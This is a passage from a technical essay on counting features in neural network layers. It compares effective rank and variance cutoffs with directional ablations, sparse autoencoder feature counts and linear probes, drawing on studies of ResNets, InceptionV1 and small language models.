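5. Compute the singular values, square them, and find the smallest number of components that reaches each cutoff.
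6. Compute the participation ratio with Chun and colleagues' correction for sampled inputs, using one position per image.
7. Report the number of images, positions and channels, the highest possible rank, and the first component's share of the variance beside the effective ranks.

In PyTorch, steps 3 to 5 take a few lines. Here `act` holds the joined activations, with the axes still in their original order.

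```python
C = act.shape[1]
X = act.permute(1, 0, 2, 3).reshape(C, -1).double()
X = X - X.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)
variances = torch.linalg.svdvals(X) ** 2
share = variances.cumsum(0) / variances.sum()
count = int((share < 0.99).sum()) + 1
```

A few extra runs can detect most of the remaining problems. Recomputing the effective rank on half the images shows whether it has levelled off. Computing it on random numbers of the same shape as the activations shows how much of a trend across layers comes from the shapes alone. Removing the 1 percent of images with the largest activations tests whether those images dominate the result, and dividing each channel by its standard deviation tests whether the result depends on the channels' scales.

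The last stage remains hard to measure on CIFAR-100 even with correct code. It has 2,048 channels and one position per image, so all 10,000 test images give about five samples per channel. Garg and colleagues' rule of 100 samples per filter would require 204,800 images, but the whole dataset has 60,000. A dataset of larger photographs would be a better choice. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size ResNet-50 was designed for, each image would give 49 positions there. Enlarging the CIFAR images to that size would give the same number of positions, but it changes the network's input and adds no detail.

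## Do high-variance directions carry the features the network uses?

With enough images and correct code, the spectrum accurately shows how much a layer's activations vary in each direction. But treating the number of directions kept by a cutoff as the number of features also assumes that the discarded directions don't matter to the network. That assumption can fail because a feature's variance is different from how often the feature appears and how much the output depends on it.

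### A rare feature below the cutoff

Suppose a feature has a direction to itself, is present in a share p of the images, and always has strength a when present. Its variance is

$$v = p(1-p)a^2$$

A feature present in 1 percent of images has the same variance as an equally strong feature present in 99 percent. A feature always present at the same strength has no variance.

The formula does not include the feature's effect on the output. If the network multiplies the feature's strength a by a weight g when computing a class score, the feature changes that score by ga whenever it is present. A rare feature can have a large g, and g does not affect the spectrum.

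Suppose a layer has 21 independent features of strength 1, all in perpendicular directions. Twenty of them are each present in half the images, so each has a variance of 0.25 and their total variance is 5. The last is present in one image in 1,000 and has a variance of about 0.001. The first 19 components explain 95 percent of the layer's variance and the first 20 explain 99.98 percent, so a 99 percent cutoff keeps 20 components and discards the rare feature. The cutoff would keep the rare feature only if it were at least about seven times as strong as the others.

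Suppose the rare feature is the blue light on an ambulance, and the network needs it to tell ambulances from vans. Deleting the last component makes the network misclassify every ambulance, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

If the blue-light feature were instead in superposition, sharing the 20 dimensions of the common features, the cutoff would not remove it, but the count would still be 20.

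### An easy and a hard feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether networks give equal variance to features with equal roles in the output. They trained a small fully connected network on lists of zeros and ones, with one output for an easy feature (the value of a single input) and another for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The two features were independent and equally common, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new data.

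They then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one around 5 percent.

That leaves up to 45 percent of the variance that neither feature explains. Each of the two outputs is a weighted sum of the layer's 64 activations, so together they depend on only two directions. All the other dimensions are irrelevant to the network's behaviour, as noted in the follow-up, but the layer's effective rank could still be much higher than 2.

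Part of the gap in explained variance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network learned the hard one. Training on the easy feature first made little difference. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Another part of the gap comes from how the network computes the hard feature. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, and the intermediate steps can account for variance that doesn't track the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs. On this broader measure, the gap was still large when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the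 network learned the hard feature first.

Features present in 10 percent of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 percent. The paper suggests that networks learn common features earlier because those features get more training updates. But some of this gap follows from the variance of a binary feature, p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones.

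Because the hard feature had low variance, it appeared on a later principal component than the easy features. In a network with one easy feature, the first two components separated inputs by the easy feature, and the hard feature appeared on the third. Each additional easy feature moved the hard feature one component later, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth.

In a related test, only the leading components of one network's activations were kept. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Deleting the leading components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature sooner than on the hard one.

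### What carries over to convolutional networks

The 50 and 5 percent figures, the experiments on training order and the principal-component tests all come from fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, Lampinen and colleagues measured only the variance that each feature explained. They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNet-18s to classify synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, using separate outputs for each property. In another task, the networks predicted the properties of one object and whether two others matched.

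| Network | Task | What explained more variance after the final spatial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | One object | Colour |
| ResNet-18 | One object | Shape |
| Both | Three objects | Colour and texture more than shape, and single properties more than matches |

Colour was the easiest property for both kinds of network to learn, so the ResNet result for one object goes against the pattern in the fully connected networks. Adding two irrelevant objects to the images, with only two possible labels per property, reversed that ResNet result. The differences were also smaller in the next layer, and very small there in the three-object task.

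Features that a convolutional network computes equally well can account for quite different shares of the variance in its activations, and the simplest feature doesn't necessarily account for the most. These shares were measured after spatial pooling, which combines positions, so they might differ in a channel matrix.

### Classifying images from a few components

A study of a real image classifier seems to point the other way. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, took a ResNet-18 that scores 92.5 percent on CIFAR-10. They recorded its activations after the initial pooling layer and after each of its eight residual blocks. They standardised the activations, projected them onto the leading principal components, and trained three simple classifiers on the result:

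- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the ten most similar training images
- a class-centre classifier, which picks the class with the closest average
- a support vector machine, which separates the classes with flat boundaries

They repeated this with more and more components, up to the full size of the layer. The component counts go beyond 2,000, but a ResNet-18 layer has at most 512 channels, so they must have used the image matrix. Their counts are therefore not comparable with counts from a channel matrix.

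For each layer and classifier, Harley and colleagues found the smallest number of components that gave 90 percent of the best accuracy. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for all three classifiers. Throughout the second half of the network, the required components explained only 20 to 40 percent of the variance. They conclude that keeping a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 percent, may not be the best way to analyse representations, since classification doesn't need most of it.

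However, 90 percent of the best accuracy is a lenient target. In the late blocks it is about 83 percent accuracy, which a classifier would reach if it matched the network on nine classes and misclassified every image of the tenth.

Two or three dimensions can separate ten classes. Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class gather tightly around their average. Ten tight clusters stay separate when projected onto almost any plane. If the ten averages were equally far apart, they would span nine dimensions with equal variance, and two or three components would hold 22 to 33 percent of the variance between classes. The shares in the study are close to this, though real clusters also have some spread. The number of components needed to recover the labels can therefore be smaller than the number of labels, so it is a poor guide to the number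 of features.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Harley and colleagues scored only the class label, which the network was trained to produce and which strongly affects its late layers. As in the projection tests described earlier, the score would not change if those layers lost features that don't affect the label. The fully connected network had a separate output for the hard feature, so the loss of that feature was obvious.

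The results from the earlier blocks of the ResNet-18 agree better with the easy-and-hard experiments. The nearest-neighbour and class-centre classifiers stopped improving after about 100 components, but the support vector machine kept improving until it used all the components. The low-variance components therefore contained class information that the other two classifiers couldn't use.

High-variance directions aren't necessarily relevant to the task. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that, in images of a simulated maze, the first principal component of DINOv2 and two similar vision encoders mostly reflected the background and other details irrelevant to navigating the maze.

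None of this shows which components the ResNet-18 itself uses, because a new classifier can learn to use any information in the activations, including information that the network's later layers don't use.

### Removing a direction

To test what the later layers use, one can remove a direction and run the rest of the network. If $w$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is an activation vector, the edited vector is

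$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

If an output is a weighted sum $u \cdot h$, removing $w$ changes it by

$$u \cdot h - u \cdot h' = (u \cdot w)(h \cdot w)$$

Variance measures only how much $h \cdot w$ varies. The other factor, $u \cdot w$, is how strongly the output responds to $w$, and it can be zero even when the variance is high. Deeper networks have no single $u$, but we can still measure the combined effect by running the remaining layers.

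Lampinen and colleagues used a similar intervention in the fully connected network, pushing activations along a feature's direction instead of removing it. They could flip the network's answer for either feature without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, so its low variance didn't make it less important to the output.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) likewise treats a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. In GPT-2, keeping 64 of 768 dimensions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99 percent of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 47 to 524. This is one small experiment on a language model, and GPT-2's dominant component, described earlier, may account for most of that 99 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence that a ResNet would suffer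 damage on the same scale.

There is evidence that the leading components matter in convolutional networks. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, 2018) subtracted the leading components from a channel matrix and passed on only the remainder. This harmed networks trained on correct labels more than networks trained on partly or fully random labels, although the networks trained on correct labels coped better with the loss of random channels.

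Other properties of the activations can also be poor guides to which features the network uses. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set individual channels to zero in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Channels that responded mainly to one class were no more important than the others. On CIFAR-10 they tended to be less important, with a correlation of −0.43 between a channel's class selectivity and the damage from zeroing it.

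Experiments that remove a direction from the activations need a suitable control. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) compares removing a direction that encodes depth in a vision transformer with removing ten random directions. This control is too weak for a leading principal component, because a random direction usually has much less variance, so removing it changes the activations less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removes whole blocks of a vision model and compares the removal with disturbances of the same size.

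The choice of test inputs also matters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) removes the directions that a language model uses to count the characters in a line, and finds a large effect only where the next token is a line break. Averaging over all the text would hide most of that effect, just as average accuracy hides the effect on ambulances.

Even if removing a direction has little effect on the right inputs, the network may still use the feature, since the same information may be available elsewhere. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. When Jiang removed such directions repeatedly and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size, most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations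 that had looked unused.

A large effect is ambiguous too if the layer has superposition, because removing one feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. In the pentagon, deleting one of the five directions leaves the other four features on a single line. Two keep 95 percent of their length and two keep 59 percent, but a decoder can no longer tell apart features that point the same way along that line. The drop in accuracy would reflect damage to all five features, even though the experimenter meant to remove only one.

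## How does effective rank compare with feature counts from dictionary learning?

Effective rank describes how variance is spread over perpendicular directions, and a layer can't have more of these than it has channels. Dictionary learning doesn't require perpendicular directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. The dictionary can have more entries than the layer has channels, but an entry is not necessarily a feature.

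### Training an SAE on channel vectors

In a convolutional layer, each training example is the vector $x$ of channel values at one position in one image. The SAE used by Bereska and colleagues turns $x$ into a code $z$ with D numbers, then rebuilds $x$ from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the dictionary entries. Training minimises

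$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the code. The researcher chooses the dictionary size D before training, usually as a multiple of the number of channels. D can exceed the number of channels because the dictionary entries don't have to be linearly independent.

In the pentagon example, suppose each of the five features is either 0 or 1, and an SAE has one entry along each feature's direction. When one feature is present, the activation vector has a projection of 1 onto that feature's direction and 0.31 onto each neighbouring one. If the encoder multiplies every projection by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, the result is 1 for the feature that is present and at most about zero for the other four, which the ReLU then removes. The SAE can therefore identify five features from two channels, whereas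 principal component analysis finds only two directions. This works only because two features that aren't neighbours rarely occur together. When they do, only the entry for the feature between them activates.

The penalty also doesn't exclude features for being rare, as a variance cutoff can. Suppose a feature has a direction to itself, of length 1, and strength $a$ when present. The best code value is then $a - \lambda/2$, and using the entry lowers the loss on that input by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. An entry therefore lowers the loss whenever $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, however rare the feature is. For example, an entry for the blue light on the ambulance, which a 99 percent cutoff discarded, would lower the loss.

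A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may miss a feature that the layer represents. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which some features occurred much more often than others. Two common SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the feature directions, almost all of them for the most frequent features.

### Four kinds of count

Several numbers from an SAE could be called a feature count. The figures below are from one 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, which Bereska and colleagues analysed with an SAE that others had trained.

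| Count | What it includes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Every entry | 32,768 |
| Active entries | Entries that activate on at least one sample | About 21,000 |
| Interpretable entries | Entries whose activity someone can describe | Not reported |
| Effective features | Entries weighted by their share of the activity | 5,600 |

Researchers choose the dictionary size, so it doesn't measure a property of the layer. The number of active entries depends on both the layer and the sample, since a rare entry is counted if it activates even once. Even the weighted count is uncertain here, because a figure in the same paper gives it as about 10,000.

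Counting interpretable entries requires someone to judge them, and people find patterns easily. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model. Annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction and looked for a common pattern. They found a pattern in 80 percent of cases for the model's own coordinates, 82 percent for random directions, and only 14 percent for randomly chosen sets of sentences. So a direction can have a convincing description without being a feature the network uses.

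An active entry may also be irrelevant to the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested which of the 512 most active entries of a Pythia-70M SAE helped to predict whether a film review was positive. It compared each entry with an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the labels, and only 129 entries passed. The paper treats the rest as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, since an entry for the past tense could be a genuine feature with no bearing on sentiment.

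### Effective features

The weighted count comes from Bereska and colleagues, who wanted a measure of superposition that works without knowing the true features. They first add up each entry's activity over all the samples. If $a_i$ is the total for entry $i$, that entry's share of the activity in the whole dictionary is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + \dots + a_D}$$

They then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares and divide it by N, the number of neurons:

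$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

F is the number of effective features, and a $\psi$ above 1 is interpreted as superposition. In a convolutional layer, N is the number of channels and the samples are positions, so an edge detector that activates all over an image counts as one dictionary entry.

F uses the same formula as Roy and Vetterli's entropy rank, but with one share per dictionary entry instead of one per singular value, so its maximum is the dictionary size D rather than the number of channels. For the pentagon, five equally active entries give an F of 5 and a $\psi$ of 2.5, while the entropy rank of the activations is 2.

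The formula is one of the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count the species in a habitat. Another Hill number counts every entry with a nonzero share, and a third is the participation ratio of the shares. They differ in how much weight they give to rare entries.

F gives rare dictionary entries very little weight. The earlier layer had 20 common features, each present in half the images, and a blue-light feature present in one image in 1,000. If an SAE found all 21 and measured their strengths correctly, F would be 20.01. The blue-light feature would have its own dictionary entry but would barely affect F, much as with the variance cutoff.

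Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but F can be much smaller than that number. Each independent feature needs its own perpendicular direction, however rarely it activates. They give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the features rarely activate. In a layer with 64 channels, $\psi$ would be 50/64, or 0.78, which by their definition means no superposition. Yet 1,000 feature directions can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions. A $\psi$ below 1 therefore doesn't rule out superposition in the usual sense of more features than dimensions.

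They do say that the measure is for comparing networks, not for counting features literally.

### Does F follow the true number of features?

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models, each to represent 20 features in 5 neurons. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, so some models stored many more features than others. For each model, they trained an SAE with 40 entries on 10,000 activation vectors and compared the resulting $\psi$ with a reference value computed from the model's weights. The correlation was 0.94.

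The reference values ranged from about 1 to 4, or roughly 5 to 20 features. An effective rank of the same activations cannot exceed 5, so it could not have tracked that increase. This is the clearest advantage of the SAE count over effective rank.

A correlation of 0.94 shows that F rises and falls with the reference value, but doubling every F would not change the correlation. A high correlation is also easier to get across this wide range of sparsities than among similar models. The toy features are also independent and linear, matching the SAE's assumptions.

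A second experiment tested whether F keeps growing as the dictionary does. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each requiring it to tell whether the sum of four bits was odd. Dictionary sizes ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a $\lambda$ of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, F was still growing at the largest size.

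The authors attribute this growth to the SAE splitting single features into ever finer pieces, and compare it to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. An SAE count therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$, much as a cutoff count depends on the choice of 99 percent. At a plateau, the count no longer depends on the dictionary size, but changing the SAE's other settings can still shift every count.

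Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences provide some evidence about the absolute values of F. Their features are not sparse, so superposition shouldn't help them. F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the models to fewer dimensions than that, F fell with the width and the models eventually stopped working. F never rose clearly above the number of dimensions, as expected without superposition.

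### Adversarial training in convolutional networks

The convolutional experiments in the same paper test Elhage and colleagues' idea that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause misclassification. If so, adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify such images correctly, should reduce superposition.

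Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of effective features. In small networks, including convolutional ones, the number up to doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network width. Single-layer convolutional networks with 8 filters lost features on every task tested, while those with 64 filters gained them even with ten classes.

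In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training removed up to half of the effective features in the early layers. The count changed little in the middle layers and rose by up to four times in the late layers. At a quarter of the standard width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. The authors conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity loses some. They can't explain why, in several cases, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it.

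These counts are ratios to the same layer without adversarial training. They don't show whether any convolutional layer had more effective features than channels.

The scale of the activations could also account for part of the change. Using a dictionary entry lowers the loss only when the feature's strength exceeds $\lambda/2$, so a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 is a stricter penalty in a layer with weaker activations. If adversarial training changes the overall scale of a layer's activations, F could change even if the features do not. Effective rank doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the overall scale.

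### The spectrum of an SAE's code

The activations have only N dimensions, but the SAE's code has D numbers per sample. Bereska and colleagues tried using the spectrum of the code, rather than the activations, to merge entries that always activate together. They gave up on this because, they argue, the code's covariance matrix has rank at most N, so its eigenvalues can't reveal more than N features.

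The argument holds for a linear code. If $z = Ax$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = A\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,A^{T}$$

and the rank of this matrix can't exceed that of $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$. But their SAEs apply a ReLU, which can raise the rank.

A single neuron is enough to show this. Suppose its value $x$ is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs, −1 on another share $p$, and 0 on the rest. An SAE with two entries can code it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and subtracting the second number from the first rebuilds $x$ exactly. The code is always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), and its covariance matrix is

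$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \begin{pmatrix} p(1-p) & -p^2 \\ -p^2 & p(1-p) \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $p$ and $p - 2p^2$. If $p$ is 5 percent, they are 0.05 and 0.045, so the code has rank 2 although the layer has one neuron. The formula in the paper doesn't subtract the mean, so it gives 0.05 for both eigenvalues, and the rank is still 2. Similarly, the five-entry code for the pentagon has rank 5.

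The code's rank can therefore exceed N, but a high rank doesn't prove that the layer has more than N features. If $x$ were an ordinary Gaussian variable, the same two-entry code would still have rank 2, even though there would be no reason to think that $x$ stored two features.

The spectrum would also correct only one kind of double counting. Two entries that always activate together in a fixed ratio add one dimension to the spectrum but count as two in F. If an SAE instead splits a feature into entries that activate on different inputs, each entry adds its own dimension.

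### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known SAE results on a convolutional network concern InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Starting in 2020, a group of researchers tried to work out what its individual neurons do (a neuron here is a channel). They described a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a particular orientation, but the family had gaps in the orientations it covered. They also found many polysemantic neurons they couldn't explain.

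Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of channels. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, with strongly activated positions more likely to be chosen. On artificial curves, some SAE features matched known curve detectors and others responded to the missing orientations.

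Other entries separated the mixed responses of single neurons. For example, one neuron responded to boundaries, and more strongly when one side was fur. The SAE had one entry for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

Whether a second neuron takes part in two features or three depends on the SAE's sparsity penalty, $\lambda$. The neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE split it mainly into three entries: one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with higher values of $\lambda$. The double-curve entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger.

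It also matters which channels the SAE is trained on. Many InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton first trained SAEs on one branch at a time to save computation. A later SAE, trained on a whole layer, showed that many features were spread over several branches. Even the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80 percent of their positive weight there, so an SAE trained on one branch can miss part of what such features represent.

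A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), covers five later layers. Its SAEs keep the 32 largest code values for each activation vector and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Bozoukov chose this design partly to avoid dead entries, which never activate. Dead entries can make up most of a dictionary. In an SAE with 34 million entries that Anthropic trained on a language model's activations, only 12 million were alive.

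With 16 entries per channel, the SAEs found features for animals facing left or right, for parts of animals and for particular kinds of dog. Many of these were concentrated in the 5 × 5 branches, and the colour features of one layer were mostly in a 1 × 1 branch.

Both papers present examples and do not estimate how many features a layer has. A curve detector that matches no single channel also doesn't prove superposition, since the feature directions could be perpendicular but rotated away from the channels. But the examples do show that a curve detector was missing. Effective rank could not show this, since it would only indicate that the layer varies in, say, 50 directions.

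### Why the counts can be wrong

SAEs can divide one feature among many entries. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that used data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, where the only feature is which cloud a point belongs to. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries achieved a lower training loss than the best two-entry dictionary, so better training would not solve the problem.

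SAEs can also split a feature that varies along a curve. The layer described earlier, which represents an edge's orientation as a position on a circle, has an effective rank of 2. An SAE with ten dictionary entries could assign a tenth of the circle to each, so F would be 10. With 50 entries, F could be 50. Neither method counts orientation as one feature, but the effective rank stays at 2, while the SAE count depends on the size of the dictionary. Something similar seems to happen in language models. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whom Shi and colleagues cite, found that SAEs spread such curves over far more entries than the curves have dimensions.

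In absorption, a specific entry also encodes a general feature, so the general feature's own entry stays inactive on some inputs where that feature is present. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" have perpendicular directions, and every poodle activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one entry along each direction has a total activity of 2 on a poodle. If the poodle entry instead equals the sum of the two directions, the dog entry can stay inactive on poodles. The reconstruction is just as good, but the total activity is 1, so the penalty is lower.

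If 5 percent of samples contain a poodle and 10 percent contain another dog, this change raises F from 1.75 to 1.89, although the network still has the same two features. Shi and colleagues stress that absorption can occur without superposition. They also report a real case in a language model, where an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

Small dictionaries can merge features that tend to occur together, so the feature count can be too low as well as too high.

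The result also depends on the design of the SAE. In another test by Korznikov and colleagues, the data had 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, and each SAE had 3,200 dictionary entries. Two designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A third design recovered 99.9 percent of the true directions. Nobody knows the true directions in a real layer, so good reconstruction would not show whether an SAE had found them.

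Two SAEs of the same design can also differ because training starts from random values. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 entries on the same data, and 94 percent of the entries in the first had a reasonably close counterpart in the second, which is fairly reassuring for a feature count. Dictionary size was a bigger problem. When they trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, 2,304 new directions explained 55 percent of the variance, so many entries may be combinations of simpler ones.

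A dictionary entry can match a feature's direction and still not detect the feature. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model and found 22 features that each had a closely matching entry. Two of these features never activated their matching entry in a good SAE, and 17 never did in a poor one. One cause is that the matching rule ignores sign, so a feature can match an entry that points the opposite way and responds only to another feature. Counting matched directions would then count that entry twice.

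SAEs can also find seemingly meaningful entries in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each entry and then used it to predict where the entry would activate. These predictions often scored similarly for the trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. However, entries in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

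More specific tests better separate trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as reported by Shi and colleagues, tried to reconstruct the positions of chess pieces from SAE entries for chess-playing transformers. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained network and 0.01 on a random one. For an image classifier, a sensible control is to train the same SAE on an untrained copy of the network and compare the feature counts, just as one would compare an effective rank with that of random numbers.

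All these faults are in the estimation method. They make it hard to say how many features a layer has, but they aren't evidence against superposition.

### Measuring both on one layer

None of the SAE studies discussed here reports both an effective rank and an SAE count for the same convolutional layer. Bereska and colleagues come closest when they remark that F rises early and then falls across the layers of Pythia-70M, as intrinsic dimension did in earlier work on other networks. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the activations lie, so it differs from effective rank.

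It is therefore unclear whether effective rank would have missed the fourfold increase in the late layers of the ResNet-18. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of channels, but it may have been far enough below that limit to quadruple too. Richter and colleagues' full-width ResNet-18, trained on different images, used on average only about 12 percent of its dimensions at a 99 percent cutoff.

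A fair comparison requires computing both measures from the same activation vectors. The InceptionV1 studies chose strongly activated positions, which leaves out much of the background. This saves computation but changes each dictionary entry's share of the activity. An effective rank computed from all positions would therefore describe a different set of vectors.

The two measures would also have to treat the mean in the same way. Researchers normally subtract the mean before computing the spectrum. The SAEs that Bereska and colleagues trained have no constant term in the decoder, so unless the activations are centred first, some entries may have to stay active on every input to reconstruct the mean. If 100 equally active features account for half of the total activity and one such entry accounts for the other half, F is 20 instead of 100.

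## How does effective rank compare with what probes can find?

A sparse autoencoder learns directions that nobody has named in advance. Probing starts with a named concept and tests whether a simple classifier can detect it from the activations. To get a feature count this way, a researcher would:

1. choose a list of concepts and label a set of images with them
2. record the layer's activations and train a classifier for each concept, usually a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold
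3. test each classifier on new images and count it as a success if it reaches a chosen score, such as 90 percent accuracy
4. repeat the procedure with random labels or an untrained network, and discard successes that these controls can match

The concept should appear in about half of the test images. Otherwise, a probe for a concept present in 1 percent of images could reach 99 percent accuracy by always predicting that the concept is absent.

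*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trains ten probes with the same settings on each layer of models that process both images and text, then averages their accuracy after correcting for chance. For spatial and orientation tasks, it compares probes trained on activations averaged over the whole image with probes trained on regional averages. The choice of what to average affects probe results, much as flattening activations affects their spectrum.

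### Five features in two dimensions

Effective rank doesn't limit the number of probes that can succeed. Suppose the pentagon's five features, which share two dimensions, appear one at a time, each with strength 1. The projection onto a feature's direction is then 1 when that feature is present and at most 0.31 otherwise, so five probes, each with a threshold of 0.65, can detect all five features without error.

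Linear probes would also work for a thousand features spread evenly around a circle, because a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. But the projections of neighbouring features would differ by only 0.00002, so even slight noise would make the probes fail.

The limit applies again if probes must predict a feature's value with a weighted sum and no threshold. A probe's score is then the share of the feature's variance it explains. For uncorrelated features, the best probes' scores add up to at most the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues derive an equivalent bound on reconstruction error for features with equal variance. If the pentagon's features are independent, each probe explains 40 percent of the variance, for a total of 2. In a layer with 64 channels, at most 71 uncorrelated features could each score 90 percent.

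### Labels that are not features

A probe count can also be too high. Suppose each input contains exactly one of the pentagon's five features, so every activation vector lies on one of five corners. There are 32 ways to split the corners into two groups, and a probe could be trained to predict each split.

| Split of the five corners | Number of splits | Can a straight line separate the groups? |
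|---|---|---|
| All five on one side | 2 | Yes, trivially |
| One corner against four | 10 | Yes |
| Two neighbouring corners against three | 10 | Yes |
| Two corners that aren't neighbours against three | 10 | No |

A linear probe can learn 22 of the 32 labels. Ten of these remain if we leave out the two trivial ones and count each label and its opposite once. Five are the original features, and five are combinations such as "feature 1 or feature 2". If those two features were "cat" and "dog", a probe for "pet" would succeed even if the layer had no separate feature for pets. A probe for "feature 1 or feature 3" would fail, although the layer represents both features.

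If the five features had perpendicular directions instead, a linear probe could learn each of the 32 labels. Probes would therefore succeed on more labels in the layer without superposition than in the pentagon, even though both have five features. When the list of labels is unrestricted, the number of successful probes partly reflects the number of dimensions, which is what effective rank measures.

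This could happen in the last layers of an image classifier. If the activations for ten classes form ten tight clusters whose averages span nine dimensions, a linear probe can separate any group of classes from the rest. Probes could then find 511 labels, including "frog, ship or truck". Testing on new images would not expose the problem, because new images of a class land in the same cluster.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that give each word a random label to check whether a probe of a language model has merely memorised words. A similar test for an image classifier could give each class a random label. If probes for these random groups of classes work as well as a probe for "vehicle", the vehicle probe's success is not evidence of a separate vehicle feature.

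Untrained networks are a useful control because combinations of features can be readable without training. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a linear map can approximately read every pairwise AND of the input features (4,950 pairs for 100 features) from a suitable random one-layer network. Shi and colleagues also report that probes on an untrained chess-playing transformer scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the syntax of the game transcript.

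A probe that passes these controls still doesn't show that the network uses the concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) therefore combines probes with steering in models that recognise individual animals. Steering pushes activations along a concept's direction to test whether that direction affects the model's identity predictions.

### Concepts missing from the list

The count also can't exceed the number of concepts in the list. If a layer represents 5,000 features and the list has 1,000 concepts, the count is at most 1,000. This problem already appeared in early work on convolutional networks.

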